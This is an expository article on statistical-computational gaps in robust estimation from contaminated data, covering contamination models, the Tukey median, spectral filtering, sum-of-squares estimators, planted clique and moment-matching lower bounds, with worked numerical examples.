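# Statistical–computational gaps in robust estimation and learning from contaminated data

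## Corrupted data and the two standards of success

Robust statistics studies estimation from data that only partly follow the assumed model. Most of the data come from the distribution of interest, but a fraction ε comes from another source, such as a faulty sensor, a mislabelled batch, or an attacker who planted entries to change what a machine-learning model learns (data poisoning). Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and for most of that time they asked how accurate any estimate could be. Theoretical computer scientists later added a second standard, the accuracy an algorithm can reach in reasonable time. The two standards seem to differ for several basic tasks, and this difference is called an information–computation gap. Poisoned data inside such a gap would be detectable by exhaustive search but not by any known fast test.

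### Two ways to corrupt a distribution

In additive contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data come from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and the adversary chooses Q freely. The adversary can only add points, not remove them. If P is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, ε is 5%, and Q puts all its mass at 10, the average of the data moves from 0 to 0.5. If Q puts its mass at 1,000 instead, the average moves to 50.

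In total-variation contamination, the data can come from any distribution within total-variation distance ε of P. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The adversary can now delete mass as well as add it. In the Gaussian example, the adversary could move the lowest 5% of the points to 10, which raises the average to about 0.6 and removes the lower tail.

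Deletion can even remove all information about the mean. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a distribution in which the mean occurs with probability ε and no other value ever repeats. On clean data, one can find the mean by drawing samples until a value appears twice, but an adversary can delete every copy of that value. This is why every positive result in the field assumes something about P, for instance that it is Gaussian or has bounded variance.

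Additive contamination is a special case of total-variation contamination, because the clean and corrupted probabilities of any event A differ by ε(P(A) − Q(A)), which is at most ε (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020, *When does the Tukey Median work?*). So an algorithm that tolerates total-variation contamination also tolerates additive contamination, and a hardness result proved for an additive adversary holds for both. An even stronger adversary inspects the sample and then replaces εn of the n points. For labelled examples, the corresponding model is nasty noise, a stronger form of malicious noise.

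### The best possible estimate of a mean

The standard test case is a Gaussian in d dimensions with unknown mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. The analyst gets n samples and must estimate μ with small Euclidean error. On clean data, the sample average has error of order √(d/n), and no estimator improves on that by more than a constant factor.

When an adversary corrupts an ε fraction of the data, the error in estimating a Gaussian's mean is at least of order ε, however much data there is. This holds even for an additive adversary. Two Gaussians whose means are a distance of order ε apart overlap so much that the adversary can add a different ε share of noise to each and produce exactly the same mixture. It is then impossible to tell from the mixture which mean is the true one.

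In one dimension the median reaches this floor. Moving 5% of a standard Gaussian's mass to 10, or to 1,000, shifts its median by only about 0.07. Taking a separate median for each coordinate does badly in d dimensions, because errors of order ε in each of the d coordinates combine to give an error of order ε√d. With ε = 1% and d = 10,000, the error is of order 1, a hundred times the floor. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, grows at the same rate.

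John Tukey's generalisation of the median does not. Take a candidate point and consider every hyperplane through it. Each hyperplane splits the data in two, and the Tukey depth of the point is the smallest fraction of the data that any of these splits leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point. Zhu and colleagues' proof that it works is short enough to give here, for the case of unlimited data:

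- In the clean Gaussian, μ has depth 1/2. The adversary changes the mass of any half-space by at most ε, so μ still has depth at least 1/2 − ε in the corrupted data.
- The Tukey median is at least as deep as μ, so its depth in the corrupted data is also at least 1/2 − ε. Undoing the corruption costs at most another ε, which leaves a clean depth of at least 1/2 − 2ε.
- A point at a small distance t from μ has clean depth of about 1/2 − 0.4t. So t is at most about 5ε.

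Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives an error of order √(d/n) + ε for finite data, so about d/ε² samples bring the first term down to the size of the second. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, point out that accuracy ε takes about d/ε² samples even without corruption. By the first standard, robustness therefore requires about the same number of samples here, and corruption only adds an error floor of order ε.

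The guarantee needs ε to be small. For symmetric distributions in three or more dimensions, Zhu and colleagues find that an additive adversary can move the Tukey median arbitrarily far once ε reaches 1/3, and a total-variation adversary can do so once ε reaches 1/4. Their example for the total-variation adversary is a flat square in three-dimensional space with a quarter of the probability at each corner. The adversary lifts one corner out of the plane and shifts it slightly, so that the four points form a tetrahedron. Every point inside the tetrahedron then has depth 1/4 and is a Tukey median. This includes points near the lifted corner, and the adversary can raise that corner as high as they like.

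### Searching every direction

The Tukey median is hard to compute because its definition involves every hyperplane. Diakonikolas and Kane give an explicit procedure that reaches the same error by brute force. It starts from a finite list of directions, dense enough that any direction lies close to one on the list. For each listed direction, the algorithm projects the data onto that line and takes the ordinary median. It then looks for a point whose projection onto each line is within a constant times ε of that line's median. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find such a point. One always exists, since μ satisfies them all. Any point much further than ε from μ violates the condition for some listed direction close to the line joining the two points.

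The list must contain 2^O(d) directions because each direction covers only a small cap of the sphere, and the cap's share of the surface shrinks exponentially as d grows. A random sample of directions cannot replace the list. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the adversary chose, with an overlap of about 1/√d, so most projections barely show the corruption. At d = 100, which is small for modern data, checking 2^100 directions at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

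Computing the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which none has been found in decades. Hopkins and Li (2019) caution in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* that this result applies to worst-case collections of points. It also concerns a single estimator, and a different one might reach the same error quickly. Until 2016, according to Kamath, every known method either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with the dimension. The spectral filter, which looks for directions of suspiciously high variance, was one of the methods that avoided both problems.

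### Two forms of the gap

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of its input size n. This is a loose standard, since it allows a running time of n^20, which would be useless in practice. A task with no algorithm that meets even this standard is infeasible for large inputs.

A gap can take two forms. Fast algorithms may have a larger error than the best possible algorithm given the same data, or they may need more samples to reach the same error. The table lists two examples of each form, omitting constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

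| Task with an ε fraction corrupted | Any algorithm | Best known fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, total-variation contamination | error ε | error ε√log(1/ε) |
| Mean of a distribution with bounded fourth moments | error ε^(3/4) | error ε^(1/2) |
| Gaussian covariance to constant accuracy in spectral norm | d samples | d² samples |
| Gaussian mean with only k nonzero coordinates | k samples | k² samples |

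The error gaps are modest at realistic values of ε. At ε = 1%, the extra factor is about two in the first row and about three in the second. The sample gaps can be much larger, with a factor of 1,000 for a covariance matrix in 1,000 dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues stress that, oddly, both sample gaps vanish on clean data. The ordinary sample covariance is fast to compute and needs only about d samples, and a truncated average recovers a sparse mean from about k log d samples. Corrupting a small constant fraction of the data leaves the information-theoretic sample requirement essentially unchanged but appears to square the number of samples a fast algorithm needs.

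*Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, still lists the second row as open, with all known fast algorithms having an error of ε^(1/2) when the number of bounded moments is a constant.

### Telling two distributions apart

Each gap involves the problem of telling two distributions apart. Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if no test, given the available data, does noticeably better than guessing which one the data came from. They are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test does. The first property implies the second. The interesting cases are those in which some test can distinguish the distributions but no polynomial-time test can.

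The usual example comes from random graphs. In the first version, a fair coin toss for each pair of N vertices decides whether an edge joins them. The second version then picks k vertices at random and adds every missing edge between them, so that they form a clique. The task is to tell which version produced a given graph. *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*, by Merrill and Tsilivis, works through the counting argument. A given set of k vertices forms a clique by chance with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Once k exceeds roughly 2 log₂ N, this probability is so small that a clique of size k is unlikely to appear by chance anywhere in the graph, despite the number of possible sets.

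With a million vertices, the threshold is about 40. The expected number of chance cliques of size 100 is below 2^(−3000), so a clique of that size was almost certainly planted. Finding it is difficult, because a search through groups of about 40 vertices would have to examine more than 10^190 of them. The simplest fast test counts edges, but the planted clique adds only about 2,500 edges to a total that fluctuates randomly by about 350,000. The count becomes informative only when k is well above √N, which is 1,000 here.

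Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, reports that more refined polynomial-time algorithms can find cliques of size c√N for any constant c > 0, though the exponent in the running time grows as c shrinks. Decades of effort have produced nothing better, and the planted clique conjecture holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this. If it is true, then for k between the two thresholds, the planted graph is statistically distinguishable from the random graph, but no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart.

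The same division applies to poisoned data. The adversary in the ε-floor argument makes two clean sources look identical, so even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot tell them apart, but the effect on the mean is only of order ε. The poisons that matter for an information–computation gap resemble the planted clique. They leave a trace that exhaustive search would find, they can push the error above the floor, and, if the hardness conjectures hold, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the poisoned data from clean data.

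### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove these conjectures. P is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. P ≠ NP means that for some problems in NP, every fast algorithm fails on some input, but those inputs could be rare. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, yet finding a planted clique is easy when the clique is large enough, because a randomly drawn graph is rarely one of the difficult ones. A data filter also receives samples from a distribution, so worst-case hardness does not prove that its task is hard.

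Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call it a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on random inputs. They also review results showing that, under standard assumptions, this implication cannot be proved using reductions that fix all their queries to an average-case solver in advance. The results do not rule out more flexible reductions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the scenario that a proof would have to rule out, which Russell Impagliazzo named Heuristica in 1995. In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but every problem in NP has a fast algorithm that is right on almost all inputs, so planted cliques would be easy to find.

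Conversely, if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find planted cliques of any detectable size. A proof of the planted clique conjecture would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, so nobody expects one soon.

Worst-case assumptions can still be useful here. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives computational lower bounds for some learning problems from NP-hardness, provided the number of samples is also taken into account. Robust estimation is also partly a worst-case problem, since an estimator must handle every clean distribution in a class and every choice of corruption. The Washington notes express some hope of using this fact directly.

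For now the case for these gaps rests on several kinds of partial evidence:

- Lower bounds against restricted classes of algorithms. The main classes are statistical query algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data, tests built from low-degree polynomials, and the sum-of-squares hierarchy of convex programs. These theorems need no unproven assumption, but they cover only algorithms inside the class. According to *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025), they supply most of the evidence.
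- Analyses of the optimisation landscape, which show that local search gets stuck far from the answer. A different cost function may avoid the trap.
- Reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for the statistical task would also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard, such as planted clique. They apply to every algorithm and are as strong as that belief.
- Cryptographic separations, in which someone builds the hard instance deliberately and its difficulty rests on the kind of assumption that protects encrypted messages.

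Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) caution in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that different frameworks can give different predictions for the same problem, and that it is still unclear exactly how the frameworks are related.

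## What fast algorithms achieve

In 2016, two teams independently found the first fast algorithms whose error stays small in high dimensions. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala estimated a Gaussian's mean with an error that grew only as √log d with the dimension d. A team of six that included Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane achieved an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which doesn't depend on the dimension. Their work led to the spectral filter, which Diakonikolas and Kane describe as the method of choice in practice. A second family of algorithms, based on sums of squares, followed in 2017. These algorithms can use higher moments of the data, such as the average fourth power, while the filter uses only the variance.

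### Why outliers are hard to spot one at a time

Deleting the points that look strange and averaging the rest fails in high dimensions, because almost all points of a standard Gaussian lie at a distance of about √d from its mean. This method can remove anything much further out, but an outlier at distance √d looks like any other point. An adversary who places an ε fraction of the data at that distance, all in the same direction, moves the average by ε√d, an error of the same order as the coordinate-wise median's.

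The adversary could also scatter the outliers at distance √d in random directions. They might then be indistinguishable from clean data, but their effects would nearly cancel and the average would barely move. So the defender only has to deal with outliers that pull the average in the same direction, and these increase the variance in that direction.

Suppose outliers make up an ε fraction of the data and shift the average by s in some direction. On average, they must lie at least s/ε from the mean in that direction, which adds at least ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance there. If ε = 1% and the variance should be 1, a shift of 1 adds at least 100 to the variance, and a shift of 0.1 adds at least 1.

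### The spectral filter

The covariance matrix records the variance of the data in every direction at once. Standard linear algebra finds the direction in which the variance is largest (the top eigenvector) and the variance in that direction (the top eigenvalue), so there is no need to search through 2^O(d) directions. For a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows:

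1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the data.
2. Find the direction of largest variance.
3. If the variance there exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian's tails would contain, and remove all of them.
5. Go back to step 1.

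Suppose an adversary replaces 10,000 of a million points in 100 dimensions with a tight cluster at distance 10 from the mean, the typical distance for clean points. The average moves by 0.1. The variance in the direction of the cluster rises to about 1.98, while in every other direction it stays within about 0.02 of 1, so the top eigenvector points almost exactly at the cluster. Along this eigenvector, nearly all clean points lie within 5 of the mean and the outliers lie at 10, so the filter can easily remove the outliers. On the next pass, no direction has excess variance, so the filter returns the average of the remaining points.

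A more careful adversary puts the cluster at distance 3. The average now moves by only 0.03, and the top variance is about 1.08. Some clean points also lie this far out, so a cut at 2.9 on both sides removes about 3,700 of them along with the 10,000 outliers. This is acceptable because Diakonikolas and Kane only need two-thirds of the removed points to be outliers for each pass of the filter to leave the data cleaner. They prove that such a cut exists whenever the top variance exceeds 1 by a large enough multiple of ε log(1/ε), which is about 0.046 here.

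The cut relies on knowing how thin the clean tails are. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the clean data may contain distant points, and no fixed cut is safe. For this case, Diakonikolas and Kane remove points at random, each with probability proportional to a score. The ε fraction of points furthest out in the top direction are scored by their squared distance from the average, and all other points score zero. When the variance is well above its permitted level, the outliers account for at least half of the total score, so on average each pass removes at least as many outliers as clean points. With probability at least 2/3, the algorithm never loses more than a 6ε fraction of the clean data. Each pass removes at least the highest-scoring point, so there are at most n passes, and on real datasets a few are usually enough.

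*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of samples needed to the optimum, up to logarithmic factors, and tested the algorithms on synthetic and real data. The filter also works when the clean data are heavy-tailed. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) assumed only a finite covariance and found that the probability of a large error falls almost as fast as it would for data with Gaussian-like tails.

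### Why the average is safe when the filter stops

When no direction has excess variance, the average must be close to the true mean, whatever the adversary did. To see why, split the data into the surviving clean points and the outliers, and let g be the distance between the averages of the two groups. In the direction that joins these averages, the variance of the whole dataset is

(1−ε) × (variance of the clean points) + ε × (variance of the outliers) + ε(1−ε)g².

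The adversary could delete only an ε fraction of the clean points, so the variance of those that remain cannot be far below 1. If the total variance is barely above 1, the outliers can add little to it, which limits g². The outliers move the average by only εg, so they cannot move it far.

For example, suppose that ε = 1%, that there are enough data to ignore sampling noise, and that the points left after deletion have variance at most 1.05 in every direction. Deleting the outermost 1% of a Gaussian lowers its variance from 1 to about 0.925. If g is the distance between the outliers' average and the clean points' average along some direction, then 0.99 × 0.925 + 0.0099g² is at most 1.05. So g is at most 3.7, and the outliers move the overall average by at most 0.037. The deletions can shift the clean average by at most another 0.027, so the total error is at most about 0.064, regardless of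 the dimension.

Diakonikolas and Kane state the general result in terms of stability. A clean dataset is (ε, δ)-stable if removing any ε fraction of it leaves the average in every direction within δ of the true mean and the variance in every direction, measured around the true mean, within δ²/ε of 1. If an adversary corrupts an ε fraction of a stable dataset and the corrupted data has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, its average is within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) describes this result as the starting point of many robust estimation algorithms. The bound serves as a certificate because anyone can compute λ from the corrupted data without knowing which points are bad.

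About d/ε² samples from a Gaussian are stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε). The filter reduces λ to order ε log(1/ε), so both terms of the bound are of order ε√log(1/ε).

An adversary who can delete points can exploit the logarithmic factor. Suppose they take the outermost 1% of points in some direction, counting both tails, and move them all to +2.9. Removing the tails lowers the variance about as much as the new cluster raises it, so the variance stays close to 1. The filter then stops at once and returns an average off by 0.029, nearly three times ε. A histogram of the data along that direction would show the missing tails and the bump at 2.9, but the covariance matrix does not single out that direction.

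An additive adversary cannot offset the extra variance in this way. For this case, Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more elaborate polynomial-time filter with an error of order ε. If the variance exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ε in many directions, the filter removes points. If it does so in only a few, the filter uses a brute-force search within those directions and the ordinary average in the others. For total-variation contamination, Diakonikolas and colleagues also achieve an error of order ε with a filter based on higher moments, but it takes more than polynomial time.

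### What a loose bound on the variance costs

If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order √ε. For example, a dataset might have 99% of its points at 0 and 1% at 10. The clean distribution may have all its mass at 0, with the adversary adding the points at 10, or the whole dataset may be clean, since its variance is just under 1. The true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, a difference of √ε for ε = 0.01, and no algorithm can tell from the data which case holds. The filter achieves an error of order √ε under this variance assumption, so there is no statistical–computational gap.

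Stronger assumptions rule out such extreme points. If the fourth moment is at most about 1 in every direction, 1% of the clean data can lie at most about 3.2 from the mean, and the ambiguity in the mean falls to 0.032. In general, a bound on the p-th moments allows an error of order ε^(1−1/p), but Hopkins and Li know of only exponential-time algorithms that achieve this without further assumptions.

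The filter cannot take advantage of the stronger assumption, because when the true variance is below 1, the adversary can place outliers without pushing the total variance above 1. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 0.5 in some direction. The adversary can place 1% of the points at distance 7 in that direction, which moves the average by 0.07 but keeps the total variance just under 1, so the filter does not detect them. If the defender knows that the clean variance is exactly 1 in every direction, the adversary cannot do this, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that a fast algorithm then achieves ε^(1−1/p).

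The fourth moment in that direction would reveal the attack, because it should be 0.75 and the outliers add 24 to it. But finding the direction with the largest fourth moment means maximising a degree-four polynomial over a sphere, and no known fast algorithm does this on arbitrary data. The sum-of-squares method avoids this problem by assuming that the bound on the clean moments has a proof that is easy to check.

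### Sums of squares as proofs

A sum-of-squares proof shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. For example, a² + b² is always at least 2ab, because a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)². Checking the proof only requires multiplying out the brackets. The proof's degree is the highest degree of any polynomial in it, which is 2 here.

The same kind of proof can bound a moment in every direction at once. Suppose each of the d coordinates of a random point X is +1 or −1, according to an independent fair coin toss. The fourth moment in direction v, which is the average of (v·X)⁴, equals 3‖v‖⁴ − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). Therefore

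3‖v‖⁴ − (fourth moment in direction v) = 2(v₁²)² + … + 2(v_d²)².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction of length 1.

A distribution has certifiably bounded moments if it has a proof of this kind. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, define the property for any even p as the existence of a constant B for which B^p‖v‖^p minus the p-th moment in direction v is a sum of squares. A moment bound can be true without having a short proof, and Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, warn that for some distributions every proof might be exponentially long. Many natural distributions do have short proofs, including those with independent, Gaussian-like coordinates. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that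 all sub-Gaussian distributions (those whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction) have them too.

A computer can search for these proofs. Each sum of squares corresponds to a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and has one row for each product of variables up to half the degree. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can find such a matrix if one exists. *The Sum-of-Squares “proofs to algorithms” paradigm* (Schramm, 2022) gives a running time of roughly N^O(ℓ) for N variables and degree ℓ, which is polynomial when the degree is fixed. Under the kinds of constraint used in robust estimation, every true inequality has a sum-of-squares proof of some degree, but the degree may grow with N, and the search is then too slow to be useful.

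### How a proof becomes an algorithm

Schramm's lecture derives a robust mean estimator by starting from a slow algorithm. The algorithm searches for a set of n points that agrees with the corrupted data on all but εn of them and has a variance of at most 2 in every direction. Such a set exists because the original clean sample meets both conditions. The search is slow because there are many possible sets. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose the ten points that differ.

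Any set that meets the conditions has an average close to that of the clean sample, even if the set differs from the clean sample. Let zᵢ be the clean points, Zᵢ the points the search found, and b the difference between their averages.

- Both sets agree with the data on all but an ε fraction of the points, so they agree with each other on all but a 2ε fraction.
- ‖b‖² is the average of (zᵢ − Zᵢ)·b over all i. Only the points on which the two sets differ contribute to it.
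- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖b‖⁴ is at most 2ε times the average of ((zᵢ − Zᵢ)·b)².
- Both sets have bounded variance in the direction of b, so that last average is at most a constant times ‖b‖² + ‖b‖⁴.
- For small ε, it follows that ‖b‖² is at most a constant times ε, and the two averages differ by at most order √ε.

The next step is to write the search as a system of polynomial equations. Each data point yᵢ gets an unknown wᵢ, and the equation wᵢ² = wᵢ forces it to be 0 or 1. The wᵢ must add up to (1−ε)n. The equation wᵢ(Zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 makes Zᵢ equal yᵢ whenever wᵢ is 1. Another equation expresses the bound on the variance.

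Solving such a system exactly may take exponential time, so the algorithm computes a weaker object called a pseudoexpectation. This assigns a number to every product of the unknowns up to a fixed degree, as if it were the average of that product over many solutions. The numbers must be consistent with the equations, and every squared polynomial must get a non-negative value. The numbers need not be averages over any actual set of solutions, which allows a semidefinite program to find them quickly.

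Any inequality with a low-degree sum-of-squares proof also holds for the pseudoexpectation, because the difference between its two sides is a sum of squares and so has a non-negative pseudoexpectation. The argument about b has such a proof of degree 6. The pseudoexpectation of the average of the Zᵢ is therefore within order √ε of the true mean. The algorithm returns this pseudoexpectation without having to decide which data points are clean.

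With a bound on the variance, the program only matches the filter. Replacing that bound with a certifiable bound on the p-th moments reduces the error. The program then searches simultaneously for the points and for a proof that their moments are bounded. Kothari and Steurer obtain an error of order ε^(1−1/p) for the mean and ε^(1−2/p) for the covariance, and they prove that no algorithm can do better for this class of distributions. With ε = 1%, the error for the mean, ignoring constants, falls from 0.1 at p = 2 to 0.032 at p = 4 and 0.018 at p = 8. The method needs a sample of size d^O(p), and its running time also grows exponentially with p.

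A Gaussian has bounded moments of every order, so one could let p grow until the error was close to ε, but this would take about d^O(log(1/ε)) samples. Kothari, Manohar and Zhang (2021), in *Polynomial-Time Sum-of-Squares Can Robustly Estimate Mean and Covariance of Gaussians Optimally*, showed that fourth moments are enough. Their program has degree 12, uses about d²/ε² samples, and achieves error of order ε up to logarithmic factors. The fourth-moment bound alone would give only ε^(3/4). The program does better because deleting a small fraction of a Gaussian sample cannot lower its variance much in any direction, a fact the filter also relies on.

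Sum-of-squares algorithms also do better when nearly half the data are corrupt. For data with bounded covariance, Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) prove an error bound of order √(ε/(1−2ε)) in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, which is optimal for every ε below 1/2. The best bound they cite for a filter is √ε/(1−2ε). With 45% corruption, the two expressions are about 2.1 and 6.7.

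### Fast algorithms compared with the best possible

The table leaves out constants and assumes enough data for sampling error to be negligible. The last column gives the best possible error, followed by the best error that a known fast algorithm achieves.

| Task | Any algorithm | Best known fast algorithms | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, bounded covariance | √ε | √ε | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Mean, bounded p-th moments, no certificate | ε^(1−1/p) | √ε | 0.032, 0.1 (p = 4) |
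| Mean, certifiably bounded p-th moments | ε^(1−1/p) | ε^(1−1/p) | 0.032, 0.032 (p = 4) |
| Gaussian mean, additive contamination | ε | ε | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Gaussian mean, total-variation contamination | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.01, 0.021 |
| Gaussian covariance, total-variation contamination | ε | ε log(1/ε) | 0.01, 0.046 |

The last row gives the covariance error relative to the true covariance in the Frobenius norm, which combines the errors in all the matrix entries. This is stricter than the spectral norm, which measures only the error in the worst direction.

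Diakonikolas and Kane get the covariance result by reducing the problem to mean estimation. If X has mean zero, its covariance is the mean of the matrix XXᵀ, so a robust mean estimator can be applied to these matrices. The estimator requires a rough estimate of how much XXᵀ varies, which depends on the unknown covariance. The algorithm therefore starts with a crude upper bound, twice the covariance of the corrupted sample, and uses each estimate to improve the next. The entries of XXᵀ are products of Gaussian variables and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so an adversary can hide outliers further out, at a distance of order log(1/ε) instead of √log(1/ε). This accounts for the larger factor in the last row.

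### The role of certificates

Certificates can also protect the training of a machine-learning model. Each training example contributes a gradient, which is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that follows the average gradient until it is close to zero, then runs the filter on the individual gradients. If the clean gradients have bounded covariance, the filter either removes examples, more bad than good in expectation, and training resumes, or it certifies that the average gradient on clean data is also small, of order √ε. For a neural network, this certifies only that clean data would barely change the model, which may still be a poor one.

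The filter and the sum-of-squares method both rely on certifying properties of the data. The filter stops once the top eigenvalue is small enough to guarantee that the average is accurate, and the sum-of-squares program searches for a dataset together with a proof of its moment bounds. Hopkins and Li point out that all known algorithms using p-th moments need a subroutine to certify bounds on those moments. For p = 2, the subroutine is an eigenvalue calculation. For p = 4 and above, it has to rule out a bad direction among exponentially many. If no fast subroutine can do this for general data, neither method can improve on √ε in the second row of the table. A fast estimator might still be accurate without producing a proof of its accuracy, so a hardness result for certification does not by itself show that estimation is hard.

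## Hiding corruption in one unknown direction

Proving that estimation itself is hard requires data sources with different clean means that no fast algorithm can tell apart. Most lower bounds in robust statistics get these sources from a single construction. It compares a standard Gaussian in d dimensions with a distribution that is standard Gaussian in every direction except one, which the adversary picks at random and keeps secret.

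### The hidden-direction distribution

Take a direction v, written as a vector of length 1, and a distribution A on the real line. To draw a point from the hidden-direction distribution, draw x from the standard Gaussian, then replace its component along v, the number v·x, with a draw from A. The density at x is

A(v·x) × (standard Gaussian density of the part of x perpendicular to v).

If A is also standard Gaussian, the replacement changes nothing. For any other A, a histogram of enough data along v differs noticeably from a standard Gaussian, but the data along any direction perpendicular to v still follow a standard Gaussian exactly.

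Non-Gaussian component analysis is the task of finding v from samples. It comes from signal processing (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024, *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*). Lower bounds mostly concern the easier problem of telling whether a dataset came from the standard Gaussian or from a hidden-direction distribution with a random v. The analyst may even know A. Anyone who can find v can solve this problem by plotting fresh data along the direction they found, so if the easier problem is hard, finding v is hard too.

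### How a poisoned Gaussian takes this form

Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and mean δv, which lies at distance δ from the origin. The adversary adds an ε share of poison that follows some distribution q along v and is standard Gaussian in all other directions. Perpendicular to v, the clean data and the poison look the same, so the mixture is standard Gaussian there as well. It is a hidden-direction distribution with

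A = (1−ε) N(δ, 1) + ε q,

where N(δ, 1) is the Gaussian with mean δ and variance 1.

The clean mean is δv, so an accurate estimate of the mean reveals v. Conversely, Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that once v is known, the remaining problem is one-dimensional and the median can solve it.

A fast estimator whose error was always below δ/2 would let us tell the two sources apart. On standard Gaussian data it would return a point within δ/2 of the origin, and on the poisoned data it would return a point further away than that. So if no fast test can distinguish the two sources, every fast estimator has an error of at least δ/2 on one of them.

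The adversary therefore wants a large δ and an A that fast algorithms cannot distinguish from a standard Gaussian. Much of what these algorithms measure depends on moments, so in moment matching the adversary chooses A to have the same first m moments as the Gaussian. For m = 4, these moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

### Hiding a shift from the mean and the variance

Two moments are easy to match by hand. Let ε be 0.1, and let the clean data have mean δ and variance σ² along v. The adversary puts all the poison at the single value −b along v. For the mixture to have mean 0 and variance 1,

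0.9δ − 0.1b = 0 and 0.9(σ² + δ²) + 0.1b² = 1.

The equation for the mean gives b = 9δ. Substituting this into the other equation gives 0.9σ² + 9δ² = 1.

If the clean variance is 1, then 9δ² = 0.1, so δ is about 0.105 and the poison sits at about −0.95. These values give a mean of 0.9 × 0.1054 − 0.1 × 0.9487 = 0 and a variance of 0.9 × 1.0111 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 + 0.09 = 1. The poison is not extreme, since about a third of a standard Gaussian's values lie further from 0.

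If the clean variance along v is only 0.5, then 9δ² = 0.55, so δ is about 0.247 and the poison sits at about −2.22. The mean is 0.9 × 0.2472 − 0.1 × 2.2249 = 0, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.5611 + 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. The hidden shift has more than doubled because the clean data leave 0.55 of the variance for the poison instead of 0.1.

In both examples the data have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. An algorithm that uses only the mean and the covariance matrix must return the same answer whichever direction the adversary chose. The clean means for v and −v are 2δ apart, so the algorithm's error is at least δ for one of them.

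For general ε, the same calculation gives

δ² = ε(1 − (1−ε)σ²)/(1−ε).

With σ² = 1, the shift is ε/√(1−ε), barely more than ε. With σ² = 0.5, it is about √(ε/2) when ε is small. At ε = 1%, the shifts are 0.010 and 0.071. The larger one is produced by the attack from the previous section that the spectral filter could not detect.

Both examples have m = 2 and can be detected from the third moment. It should be 0, but it is about 0.20 when the clean variance is 1 and about −0.75 when that variance is 0.5.

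If the poisoned points all take the same value along v, they also leave a spike in the histogram in that direction. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) shows that the spike does not help statistical query algorithms, whose limits depend only on how many moments match.

### Matching more moments

In their 2017 paper on robust estimation, Diakonikolas and colleagues hide an error in the covariance by splitting the contamination equally between two Gaussians of variance 1, centred at a and −a along the hidden direction v. The clean data have mean 0, so the mixture is symmetric along v and its odd moments are all 0. For ε = 0.1 and a clean variance of 0.5 along v, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + a²), which equals 1 when a is about 2.12. The first moment that differs from a standard Gaussian's is then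 the fourth, which is 5.7 instead of 3. An analyst who trusts the covariance matrix would estimate the clean variance along v as 1, twice its true value.

Distributions very different from a Gaussian can match even more of its moments. Suppose a variable equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, the same as the Gaussian's. In general, a distribution on k well-chosen points can match the Gaussian's first 2k − 1 moments.

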